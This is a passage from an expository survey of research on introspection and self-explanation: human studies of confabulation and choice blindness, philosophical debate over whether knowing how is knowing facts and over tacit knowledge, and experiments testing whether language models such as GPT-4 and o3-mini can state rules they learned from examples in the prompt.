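| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. People commonly believe that good grades make a person seem intelligent, so participants could have given the same answers by relying on that belief or by knowing their own reasoning. The other ratings are more informative because the common beliefs about them were wrong. Participants who could tell what influenced them should have disagreed with the observers on these ratings, but they made much the same mistakes.

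Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers given a general description of the situation. The comparative definition of privileged access uses the same comparison. Experimenters have adapted it to language models by asking a model about AI agents in general as well as about itself.

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that several of these studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalyzed the job-application experiment and found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. The correlations in the table are crude, because each compares averages for only five factors, and an average can hide individual participants who knew exactly what had influenced them.

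Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that prevents participants from observing it. The effect of the spilled coffee, for example, is a difference between two groups. A participant read only one version of the application, so even if she remembered every thought she had while reading, she might not know how she would have rated the candidate without the spill. This is a fair point about what counts as access, but people also imply what they might have done in other circumstances when they give ordinary reasons, as when a man who says he took a job for the pay implies that he might have refused it for less.

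Their other main complaint was that nothing could refute the theory, because Nisbett and Wilson treat wrong reports as evidence against access and attribute correct ones to good guesses. The observer comparison partly answers this, because participants could have done better than the observers, which would have counted against the theory. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) counters that the comparison is confounded, and also argues that the data could reflect demand characteristics, cues that suggest to participants what answer the experimenter wants.

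These experiments also cannot be used to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations largely because they expected participants to make mistakes.

### Explanations from split-brain patients

Group results can't identify who gave a false reason. Suppose 20 of the 52 shoppers chose the stockings on the far right, when only 13 would have done so if position had no effect. Position then changed the choices of at least seven people, but the results don't show which people they were.

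Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux avoided this problem in the 1970s by studying a patient known as P.S. To treat his severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the bundle of nerve fibers that connects the brain's two hemispheres. In such patients, a picture flashed to the left of where they are looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. A picture flashed to the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

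Gazzaniga and LeDoux flashed a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, then asked P.S. to point to related pictures. His left hand pointed to a shovel and his right hand to a chicken. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The remark about the shed is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons, built from what seems likely. The snow scene had led to the choice of the shovel, but the hemisphere that explained the choice had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga later proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of behavior whatever its origin.

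The case of P.S. shows that a person can completely lack the relevant information and still answer without hesitation, but it can't show that people with intact brains lack it too. His remark about the chicken was presumably true, although he gave it together with the false one.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to identify false explanations given by individual people with no brain injury. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of these trials, the experimenter had hidden a duplicate of the other face behind each photograph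 and handed over the face the participant had rejected.

Two participants saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 saw 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. The experimenters later told participants about the trick and let them pick out any photographs they thought had been swapped. Including these later detections, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose than when they had two or five seconds, but they did no better with dissimilar faces than with similar ones. Among those who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would notice such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

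Some participants gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected. A man who had chosen a blond woman but was then shown a dark-haired one might say he had picked her for her dark hair. Many other reasons were too general to tie to either face. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and real choices.

Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, confabulation may be the norm even for real choices. The similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish this. A participant has every reason to believe she is holding the photograph she chose, so she may look at it to work out what she liked. This method misleads her after a swap but might work well otherwise. She might also remember what she liked. Some participants evidently did, because their reasons fit only the face they had originally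 chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman says he chose her for her smile.

The experiment doesn't meet the sensitivity criterion that Shanks and St. John set for tests of awareness, and Johansson and colleagues don't claim it does. They expect most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. They wanted to know what people notice in ordinary conversation, when they have no reason to be suspicious. The low detection rates are therefore evidence of how people explain themselves by default, but much weaker evidence of what they could report if they were trying to check.

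### Reports made during and after a task

Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask when people have access to their mental processes, instead of whether they do. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave an answer based on memory. In their model, people can report whatever they are currently paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle can put this information directly into words. Someone who is asked afterward has to retrieve it, and some of it will be gone. If people are asked about something they never paid attention to, they can only infer an answer.

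Ericsson and Simon think this last kind of question produced the inaccurate reports in earlier research. Their explanation would fit the stocking experiment if shoppers paid attention to the fabric but not to the position. Thinking aloud wouldn't have helped them name the position either, but it might have revealed which pairs they compared and what they noticed about each.

The wording of the question matters too. Ericsson and Simon imagine asking someone whether she used subgoals to solve a problem. A yes is weak evidence, because she could say it without remembering anything about the solution. An answer that names particular subgoals is stronger evidence if they fit the rest of her behavior, because it is hard to see how she could name them without remembering them. Many experimenters wait until the end of a long session and ask a general question about how the person did the tasks, which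 makes it easier to answer from theory rather than from memory.

Nisbett and Wilson are closer to Ericsson and Simon than they appear. They usually asked their questions within seconds or minutes, but they acknowledge that they didn't interrupt people mid-decision or tell them in advance to watch their own thinking. They also agree that people know what they are attending to, but they call this knowledge of content, not of process. They describe an acquaintance who recalled his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's last name. They count the uncle's name as an intermediate result, which leaves open how it came to mind. Ericsson and Simon treat a record of such results as evidence about the process. Such a record would also be a useful part of a faithful explanation, even though it doesn't show how each result came to mind.

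Kellogg (1982), in *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?*, found that people's reports were inaccurate when they learned a concept only by automatically registering how often things occurred. When the task led them to test hypotheses deliberately, their reports were accurate and revealed their strategy. This suggests that how a person learns a skill affects whether she can explain it, and that skills learned implicitly are harder to explain.

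### How accurately people report the weights behind their choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that people know a good deal about how they choose between options that differ in many ways, such as homes with different sizes, kitchens and amounts of traffic nearby.

In the standard model, a person gives each attribute of a home a weight *w* for how much it matters to her, and each home has a score *x* on that attribute. The value of a home is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … , and she tends to choose the home with the higher value. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.2. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.58. Home B scores 0.7 and 0.2, so its value is 0.60, and she chooses B. A renter who gave size and the kitchen equal weight would choose A.

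Many people choosing between homes use shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, counting every attribute they care about equally, or noticing which home is better on an attribute but not by how much. Earlier researchers studying awareness assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum of the attributes, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. The earlier researchers may therefore have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

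Morris and colleagues had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers estimated each person's actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in the study of movies. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their exact combination of shortcuts, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

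These results surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted, on average, that the correlation would be 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

Morris and colleagues also ran a more demanding version of the observer comparison. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights and shortcuts more accurately. The participants had no such incentive, yet their correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Observers could therefore infer a lot from the choices, but not as much as the participants knew.

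That extra knowledge could come from what people already knew about themselves rather than from introspection. A renter, for example, may have known for years that she hates small homes. If such self-knowledge explained the results, people with more experience of choosing homes or movies should have been more accurate, but they weren't. Observers demographically similar to the person they were judging probably shared more of that person's assumptions, but they did no better than other observers. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the more plausible explanation but say their data don't prove it.

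The conditions also favored accurate reports. Participants saw a table listing every attribute and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it later. The stocking shoppers had no such list, and one would probably not have included position. People may be able to report accurately how much they care about the attributes they are weighing, but fail to notice influences they would never think of as reasons.

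### What true and false reasons show about access

A false reason shows only that the person lacked access to the cause of that choice or didn't use it. A renter might know exactly how much she cares about traffic without knowing that she favors whichever home appears on the right. If she gave a false reason for a choice that was caused by position, that wouldn't justify rejecting what she says about traffic.

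People can also give accurate reasons for their choices without looking inward. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers reported how much weight they gave to test scores or financial indicators. Their reports at least partly matched their judgments. But these professionals had learned in training which factors should count, and Nisbett and Wilson suspect they could have stated the weights before seeing a single case. They recommend asking a stockbroker what weights the stockbroker next door uses. If that answer predicts his own decisions as well as his report about himself does, the accuracy of his report is not evidence that he looked inward.

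Morris and colleagues suggest changing how people choose in a way those people couldn't easily predict, perhaps with subtle visual cues, and then testing whether their reports change to match. This is difficult with people because they already have preferences and a lifetime of experience with them. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this difficulty in language models by using randomly drawn weights.

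## Philosophical arguments over whether knowing how is knowing facts

The renters in the experiments by Morris and colleagues could say fairly accurately how much each feature of a home mattered to them, while Reber's participants could not state the rules of his grammar. A theory of what skill is might explain the difference. Intellectualism is the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case, which would mean that a skilled person already knows something a sentence could express. Anti-intellectualism is the view that know-how is an ability or disposition, like being able to float, and not knowledge of propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. On this view, a skilled person may have no such knowledge to express.

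The modern dispute began with the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Most philosophers sided with him for decades, and some psychologists used his distinction to interpret their experiments. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001.

### Ryle's regress argument

Ryle argued that intellectualism would make action impossible. The following steps are from a version of his argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, applied here to his example of a clown who tumbles on purpose.

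1. When the clown tumbles, he uses his knowledge of how to tumble.
2. If intellectualism is true, this is knowledge of some fact, such as the fact that tucking in his head and rolling is a way to tumble.
3. To use his knowledge of a fact, he must contemplate that fact.
4. Contemplating a fact is also something he does, so he must use his knowledge of how to contemplate it.
5. By step 2, that is knowledge of a second fact, which by step 3 he must contemplate as well, and so on without end.

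The clown would have to complete an endless series of contemplations before tumbling. Clowns do tumble, so some part of the argument must be wrong, and Ryle concluded that it was intellectualism.

Intellectualists usually reject step 3. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room automatically turns the knob and pushes the door. She uses her knowledge that this will open the door, but she doesn't stop to formulate it. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) quote a similar example of an outfielder who automatically raises his mitt at the right moment. Knowing when to raise it looks like ordinary knowledge of a fact. If acting automatically showed that he had no such knowledge, it would rule out his knowing when to raise the mitt as well as his knowing how.

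Noë (2005) replies in *Against intellectualism* that people might contemplate facts unconsciously, so Ginet has shown only that they don't notice themselves doing it. That is possible, but the regress requires them to contemplate facts every time they use what they know, and nobody has given a good reason to think they do. Some scholars believe Ryle wanted to establish only Ginet's weaker conclusion, that people can act on what they know without contemplating it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* supports a similar reading, in which Ryle denied that an activity is intelligent only because an inner act of considering truths accompanies it.

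Other versions of the regress don't rely on contemplation. One replaces step 3 with the premise that using a fact requires knowing how to use it. Stanley answers that if using knowledge is an action that requires know-how, then using an ability should be one too, so Ryle would face the same regress. Noë's version concerns concepts. Grasping a proposition requires having the concepts in it, and having a concept can't always consist in grasping further propositions. Someone's grasp of "red" more likely consists in a tendency to apply it to red things. This seems right, but an intellectualist can accept that thinking depends on basic abilities as long as she denies that they are know-how.

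Ryle also adapted a puzzle by Lewis Carroll that bears more directly on explanation. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this as another premise but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and more statements of the same kind won't help him. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference, not having an extra piece of information. Similarly, the sentence "choose the riskier option" is useful to the lottery model only if the model can already tell which option is riskier. Any explanation in words therefore relies on some ability that it doesn't explain, though it can still be true.

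### Stanley and Williamson's analysis

Stanley and Williamson start from grammar. "Mary knows where her piano is" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question "Where is my piano?" Sentences about knowing who can play it, or what to do in an emergency, work the same way. They argue that "Mary knows how to play the piano" does too, so that it is true if she knows an answer to "How could I play the piano?" She needs only one answer, just as a person who knows a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta. Their analysis is:

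A person knows how to do something if and only if there is some relevant way of doing it that they know is a way for them to do it, and they grasp this fact under a practical mode of presentation.

The last clause deals with what philosophers call the sufficiency problem. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows that this way of swimming is a way for him to swim, but he still can't swim. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, gives the example of a spectator at Barcelona's Camp Nou stadium who sees a goal from a free kick. The spectator learns of a way he could score one but still doesn't know how to do it.

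A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose John sees in a mirror that a man's pants are on fire, without realizing that he is the man. He believes "that man's pants are on fire." A moment later he believes "*my* pants are on fire" and starts slapping at his legs. Many philosophers would say that both beliefs are about the same fact, but that he now thinks of it in a first-person way, which affects what he does. Stanley and Williamson propose that a swimmer and a beginner can likewise know the same fact about a way of swimming, but that only the swimmer thinks of it in a practical way.

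They admit that it is hard to say what a practical mode of presentation is. Carlotta Pavese has tried to explain it by comparing it to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular system can carry out and gives instructions for combining them. For example, a machine that can add and divide could find the average of 4, 6 and 11 by adding them to get 21 and dividing by 3. A machine that can't divide needs a longer program that subtracts 3 from 21 until nothing is left and counts the subtractions. Both programs give 7, but only the longer one is a practical representation of the task for the second machine. On Pavese's account, a swimmer represents swimming through instructions she can already carry out, and a beginner does not.

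This comparison helps explain why someone might know how to do a task but be unable to explain it. A system's basic operations need not correspond to words that a listener would understand or that the system could produce. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku describes carrying the 1, it describes the operations schoolchildren use, not the ones it uses to add.

### Objections to practical modes of presentation

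Noë considers the notion of a practical mode of presentation obscure and the argument for it circular. In John's case, we have independent reasons to think that his two beliefs concern the same fact, so we need something else to explain why they affect him differently. But the only reason to think that the swimmer and the beginner know the same fact is that intellectualism requires it. Stanley and Williamson therefore can't use this supposed shared fact to show that practical modes of presentation exist. John Koethe has a related worry that the notion presupposes the know-how it should explain.

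Noë also argues that Stanley and Williamson have merely replaced Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing facts with a similar one between knowing a fact practically and knowing it in other ways. Pavese's account answers the charge of obscurity well but is a weaker reply to this objection. On her account, anyone who represents a task practically has the ability to perform it, so ability is still part of what distinguishes the swimmer from the beginner.

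Stanley later tried to do without practical modes. "That is how you could swim", said to a beginner, may mean that he could swim that way after training, or that he could do so in his present physical state. Stanley suggested that knowing how to swim requires knowing a fact of the second kind, which the beginner doesn't know. In an example from Ephraim Glick's work, Mary, a strong swimmer, loses her memory of how to swim while her body stays the same. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state. If someone threw her into a pool, she would still drown. Intellectualists therefore seem to need practical modes after all, but in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015), Glick argues that practical modes don't solve the sufficiency problem either.

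Some examples are also difficult for anti-intellectualists. Stanley and Williamson describe a master pianist who loses both arms and can no longer play, but still knows how. This seems to show that know-how is not an ability. Noë compares her to a pianist without a piano, who keeps her ability but lacks what she needs to exercise it. He adds that it becomes less plausible over the years that the injured pianist still knows how to play.

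An example by Katherine Hawley is harder to handle in this way. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks her smoking annoys him. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes, she taps on the cigarette pack without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She succeeds whenever she tries, yet nearly everyone in the debate agrees that she doesn't know how to annoy him. Most anti-intellectualists therefore no longer equate know-how with a bare ability. Kieran Setiya, for instance, takes it to be a disposition to act under the guidance of one's intention.

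### Skill in amnesia

Some anti-intellectualists, including Michael Devitt, draw on neuroscience instead. Surgeons removed several structures, including the hippocampus, from the brain of a patient known as HM to relieve his severe epilepsy. Afterward he could not form new memories of facts or events. Experimenters had him trace a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror, which is very awkward at first. He got better over ten trials, although he couldn't store any new facts about how to do it.

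The argument from this case has three premises: the brain has separate systems for skills and facts, the skill system contains all motor know-how, and the fact system contains all knowledge of propositions. If all three are true, at least some know-how isn't knowledge of propositions.

Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer question the second premise, as does Pavese. HM couldn't perform the task until the experimenters told him what it was at the start of each trial, so he needed to know facts to trace the star on purpose. But those facts don't explain why he improved, because the experimenters had to repeat them every time. Critics have therefore retreated to the weaker claim that know-how involves more than the facts a person can consciously recall, which Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept.

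Pavese's other answer is to count the brain's representations of movement as practical representations, even though they contain no concepts. If she is right, HM's knowledge of how to do the task could include things he learned but could not have recalled or stated. Yuri Cath suggests instead that a person needs such representations to have know-how, but that they are not part of it.

A fine-tuned model in a new conversation is in some ways like HM at the start of a new trial. Training has changed what it does, but the conversation contains no record of the training examples. Unlike HM, who had lost brain structures he needed to form new memories of facts, the model may still be able to report the change, because fine-tuning can alter weights that it also uses to answer questions about itself.

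### Tacit knowledge in neural networks

The dispute over know-how doesn't settle what it would take for a system to contain a rule it can't state. The term tacit knowledge is often associated with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Meanwhile, Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules. W. V. Quine objected that many sets of rules would fit the same behavior, and asked what could make one of them the set that guides a speaker who can't state any of them.

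*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains Martin Davies's 1990 definition of tacit knowledge, which places it between explicit knowledge, as when a program looks up a stored rule, and mere conformity, where behavior simply matches a rule. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it that corresponds to the rule causes its behavior, even though it doesn't store the rule explicitly. Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge.

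Budding illustrates these conditions with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin." Semantic description requires that the network's inputs and outputs stand for something, as these sentences and city names do. Causal systematicity requires that cases related in meaning share a cause inside the network, so a single mechanism should produce "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, however it is worded. Syntactic structure, which here has nothing to do with grammar, requires that the network's representations of all these sentences share some physical property that triggers the mechanism.

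A network that had memorized each sentence separately might give the same answers, but it would not be causally systematic. An experimenter could tell the two networks apart by altering them. Changing the shared mechanism would affect the answers to every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, while changing a memorized link would affect only one answer. This also answers Quine, since two rules that fit the same behavior can differ in what happens when someone alters the underlying mechanism.

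Davies denied that neural networks with distributed representations could meet the third condition. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, which varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee," so there may be no single property that all inputs about coffee share. Without a shared property, nothing guarantees that those inputs activate the same mechanism.

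Budding thinks this condition is too strict for language models. A model turns words into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and gives similar lists to words with similar meanings. She proposes that related inputs need only have similar embeddings, because the model can then recognize and process them in the same way. The proposal is reasonable, but similar embeddings make a common mechanism possible without guaranteeing one. Judging whether a model has tacit knowledge under her version therefore depends heavily on evidence of causal systematicity.

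She takes that evidence from 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. They then edited weights in those layers to make the model, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually changed the model's answers to paraphrases too, and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged.

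This pattern is expected if the edited part was a common cause, but Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the tracing method may not have found where the model stores a fact. An edit can also introduce a new cause strong enough to override the old ones, which would change many answers together even if they had no common cause before.

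Budding also sets aside whether any of this counts as knowledge. One reason for doubt is that a speaker can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it. Another is that tacit knowledge seems to operate only in particular circumstances, such as forming sentences, whereas people can use a belief for many purposes. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed can take another route or warn a friend.

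This second difference matters most for self-explanation. If a single internal mechanism makes the lottery model favor the riskier option, whether the stakes are dollars, hours of waiting or points in a game, the model would meet Davies's main condition for tacit knowledge of that rule. But the mechanism may not influence the model's answer to "How do you choose?", which is a different kind of input. Davies's kind of intervention could show whether it does.

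### Whether some skills are impossible to write down

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) takes a more pessimistic view than either side in the dispute over know-how. Cheng argues that if human-readable rules described everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied IF-THEN rules gathered from interviews with specialists. Because expert systems are much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such rules exist and that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly those that such rules can't capture.

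The history of expert systems doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it shows only the limits of rules that specialists could state in interviews and engineers could write down at the time. Rules extracted from a trained model might be quite different. Even if no readable set of rules covers everything a model does, people might still be able to explain many of the valuable things it does.

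Cheng also argues that skill is hard to write down, using the story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox with perfect ease in the ancient Chinese text the *Zhuangzi*. The cook's best wrist angle at any moment depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used, which depends on his earlier wrist angle. For Cheng, the difficulty comes from these conditions being "continuously coupled," with the best value of each depending on all the others, rather than from how many there are. Words and rules are discrete, so Cheng concludes that no number of them could capture such a skill. The sociologist Harry Collins, by contrast, thinks that physics can fully explain how to ride a bicycle, but that riders can't calculate fast enough to use the explanation.

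Collins seems closer to the truth. The planets' pull on one another changes continuously as they move, yet Newton's law of gravitation states the relationship in one line of discrete symbols. A language model is an even clearer case, since it runs on digital computers. Its code and weights are a complete written description of how it turns text into output. Nobody can understand the model by reading billions of weights, but that is because the description is too long and hard to read, which is the kind of explanation Cheng rejects.

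Cheng also argues that models can't explain themselves because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem shows that any consistent system of rules that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. It does not prevent self-description, and programmers have long written short programs that print their own complete code.

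Even if a complete explanation were impossible, a partial one could be faithful. Suppose a light is wired to 30 switches so that flipping any one of them toggles it. Whether the light is on when switch 7 is up depends on the other 29, and a list of every combination would have more than a billion lines. Someone who flips switch 7 can still correctly say the light came on because she flipped it. If she says the light is on whenever switch 7 is up, she will be wrong for half the combinations in which it is up. When causes interact like this, a model's simple explanation of one output may be right even though the matching description of its general behavior is wrong. The wiring also has a short, complete description, which is that the light is on when an odd number of switches are up.

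The causes of a model's behavior may be much less tangled than this. Suppose a developer tests the lottery model on 1,000 pairs of lotteries. Changing which option is riskier alters the model's choice in 900 of them, and changing the order of the options alters it in 30. The explanation "I chose it because it was riskier" would then usually be faithful, though incomplete. "The order made no difference" would sometimes be false, like the stocking shoppers' denials that position had affected them. Cheng allows for partial explanations, saying that local and approximate accounts of how a network works are useful for science and safety.

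Something can resist being spelled out in full and still have a true general description. One example is a computer memory described in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026). The memory searches along chains of linked records and multiplies its confidence at each step. With a confidence of 0.9 per step, a two-step route scores 0.81 and a five-step route about 0.59, so shorter routes rank higher. The scores differ only because some storage errors are left uncorrected. Repairing every error makes each record exactly recoverable but raises every confidence to 1, which removes the ranking. Chuma and colleagues compare this to Polanyi's pianist, who falters when he attends to his fingers. Yet they can still state the general law behind the ranking, that confidence falls with each step. Their memory is not a language model, and two of them work for a company that sells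 a version of it, but the distinction between spelling something out in full and describing it in general doesn't depend on how well the product works.

### Knowing how to do something and being able to say how

Devitt and others argue that if knowing how were knowing facts, skilled people should be able to state those facts, and often they can't. This assumes that anyone who knows a fact can put it into words. Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1968 that knowing how to do a task is different from knowing how to explain it. An intellectualist can say that a skilled person knows a fact about her task but not how to express it.

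Stanley argues that, in a sense, a person can always express their knowledge of how to do something. He imagines a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handers but can act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer has then expressed something true that he knows. A model could do something similar by producing a few typical choices and saying "I choose like this." But a demonstration may show only part of the boxer's way of fighting, and it doesn't show which features matter. The developer who asks the lottery model how it chooses already has plenty of examples, so a few more would add little.

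People can also be wrong about how they perform their skills. When ball players catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead of it at least once during its flight, though they believe they watch it the whole way. One intellectualist reply uses a theory of belief associated with Robert Stalnaker, on which to believe something is mainly to be disposed to act as if it were true. On this theory, a player can believe that looking ahead is a way to catch the ball, because he reliably acts on it, while sincerely saying that he never takes his eyes off the ball. This reply defends intellectualism by separating what people believe from what they would say, so it gives us no reason to expect their explanations to be accurate.

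Anti-intellectualists can accept that skilled people may be able to explain their skills, because an ability has causes and limits, and people can learn facts about both. Noë distinguishes knowing how to do something, which he takes to be an ability, from knowing how it is done, which he agrees is knowledge of propositions. A ski instructor may have both kinds of knowledge. Edward Craig, another anti-intellectualist, suggests that knowing how to do something amounts to being able to teach it to others, though a teacher may do this by demonstration.

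The positions do disagree about what stands between a skill and an explanation of it.

| Position | What it predicts about self-explanation | Where it locates the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectualism | A skilled person knows a relevant fact but may be able to express it only by demonstration | Putting practical knowledge into words |
| Anti-intellectualism | Skill alone gives a person nothing to state, but she may also know true facts about her ability | Gaining separate knowledge of the ability |
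| Tacit knowledge, as Davies and Budding define it | An internal rule may guide performance with or without affecting reports | The causal connection between the rule and the report |
| Cheng's view that skill can't be written down | A complete explanation is impossible, though partial ones may be useful | The mismatch between discrete words and continuous processes |

A listener can't reliably test whether an explanation of a skill is accurate by trying to learn the skill from it. Ted Poston points out that telling someone how to swim doesn't normally make him able to swim, although telling him that Turin is in northern Italy is enough for him to know it. A true explanation of a skill may therefore fail to teach it. An explanation can also teach a skill without describing how the explainer does it. For example, a child could learn to add from Claude's description of carrying the 1, even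 though Claude doesn't add that way.

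## Experiments asking models to state rules learned from examples in the prompt

A researcher can teach a language model a rule by putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The prompt might list 64 short strings of words, labeled True if they contain the word "lizard" and False if they don't. The model labels new strings, and the researcher asks it to state the rule. A model that labels the strings correctly but can't state the rule shows the kind of dissociation that Reber reported in people.

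Learning from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model learns this way depends on the prompt. Reber's participants had to describe his grammar from memory, but a model can still use the examples when it answers. It may work out the rule only when asked to state it, as any other reader of the prompt could.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 on simple rules

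Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, ran an early version of this experiment. They did most of the work by June 2023, with models now long out of date, but took unusual care to check that the models were following the rules. Each string had five words or digits, and there were 29 kinds of rule, such as "starts with the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit."

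Sherburn and colleagues also tested the models on altered strings, because a model that correctly labels strings containing "dog" might not treat "DOG" the same way. The strings had changes such as capital letters, misspellings, synonyms, or an instruction to label the string True. The researchers then looked at the three kinds of rule each model had followed best on ordinary strings.

| Model | Labeling ordinary strings | Labeling altered strings | Choosing the rule from two options | Stating the rule freely |
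|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

GPT-3 followed its three best rules nearly as well as GPT-4 did, but was no better than a coin flip at recognizing them. A model's stated rule could differ from the experimenters' rule and still describe well how the model labeled strings, so Sherburn and colleagues checked several hundred statements by hand. They found no such case. The wrong statements contradicted the examples in the prompt.

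They also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labeled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten kinds of rule, but it still stated none of the rules correctly. They then trained it on correct explanations for nine of the ten kinds and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. It explained the rule correctly 40% of the time when the string had to contain two given words in alphabetical order, 15% for a given word and a digit, 5% for a given word alone, and never for the other seven kinds. It often named the right word but the wrong rule. For example, when the rule was that the string contained "broke," it wrote that "broke" was in fourth position and not capitalized.

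These failures are less informative about self-knowledge than they look. The prompts for the fine-tuned model still contained 32 labeled examples, and Sherburn and colleagues had found that a person could work out any of the rules from 16. GPT-3 therefore failed at a task that required no knowledge of its own workings. Sherburn and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have done little more than attach a simple classifier to the network's final layer, which the model could not have described, but they did not test this.

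They are also cautious about GPT-4's success because their method can't show whether the model examined how it was labeling the strings or wrote the most likely continuation of a list of examples.

### Made-up languages

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, using three experiments that psychologists had designed for people. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason before answering.

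In the first experiment, Ma and Xu gave the models short stories containing nine made-up nouns. In one version, five nouns formed their plural with *-ka* (one *mawg*, six *mawgka*), and the other four each had a different ending. In the other version, only three nouns took *-ka* and six were exceptions. The models then filled in plurals for new nouns, and Ma and Xu asked them how they had chosen the plurals and what patterns they had noticed. They ran each model 15 times on each version.

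| Model and version | New plurals ending in *-ka* | Runs that named *-ka* as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five regular nouns | 76% | 10 of 15 |
| o3-mini, three regular nouns | 57% | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o, five regular nouns | 42% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-4o, three regular nouns | 5% | 0 of 15 |

In the version with three regular nouns, the o3-mini runs that named *-ka* tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.66. The other version showed no significant correlation, perhaps because most runs used *-ka* so often that their usage hardly differed.

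The correlation of 0.66 is what we would expect if the same knowledge produced both the plurals and the explanation. But Ma and Xu asked their questions after the test, in the same conversation, so a model that had just written *-ka* many times could have based its explanation on those answers. They also used only three orderings of the stories, with five runs each. An ordering that made *-ka* prominent could have led the model both to use it and to name it, without either depending on the other.

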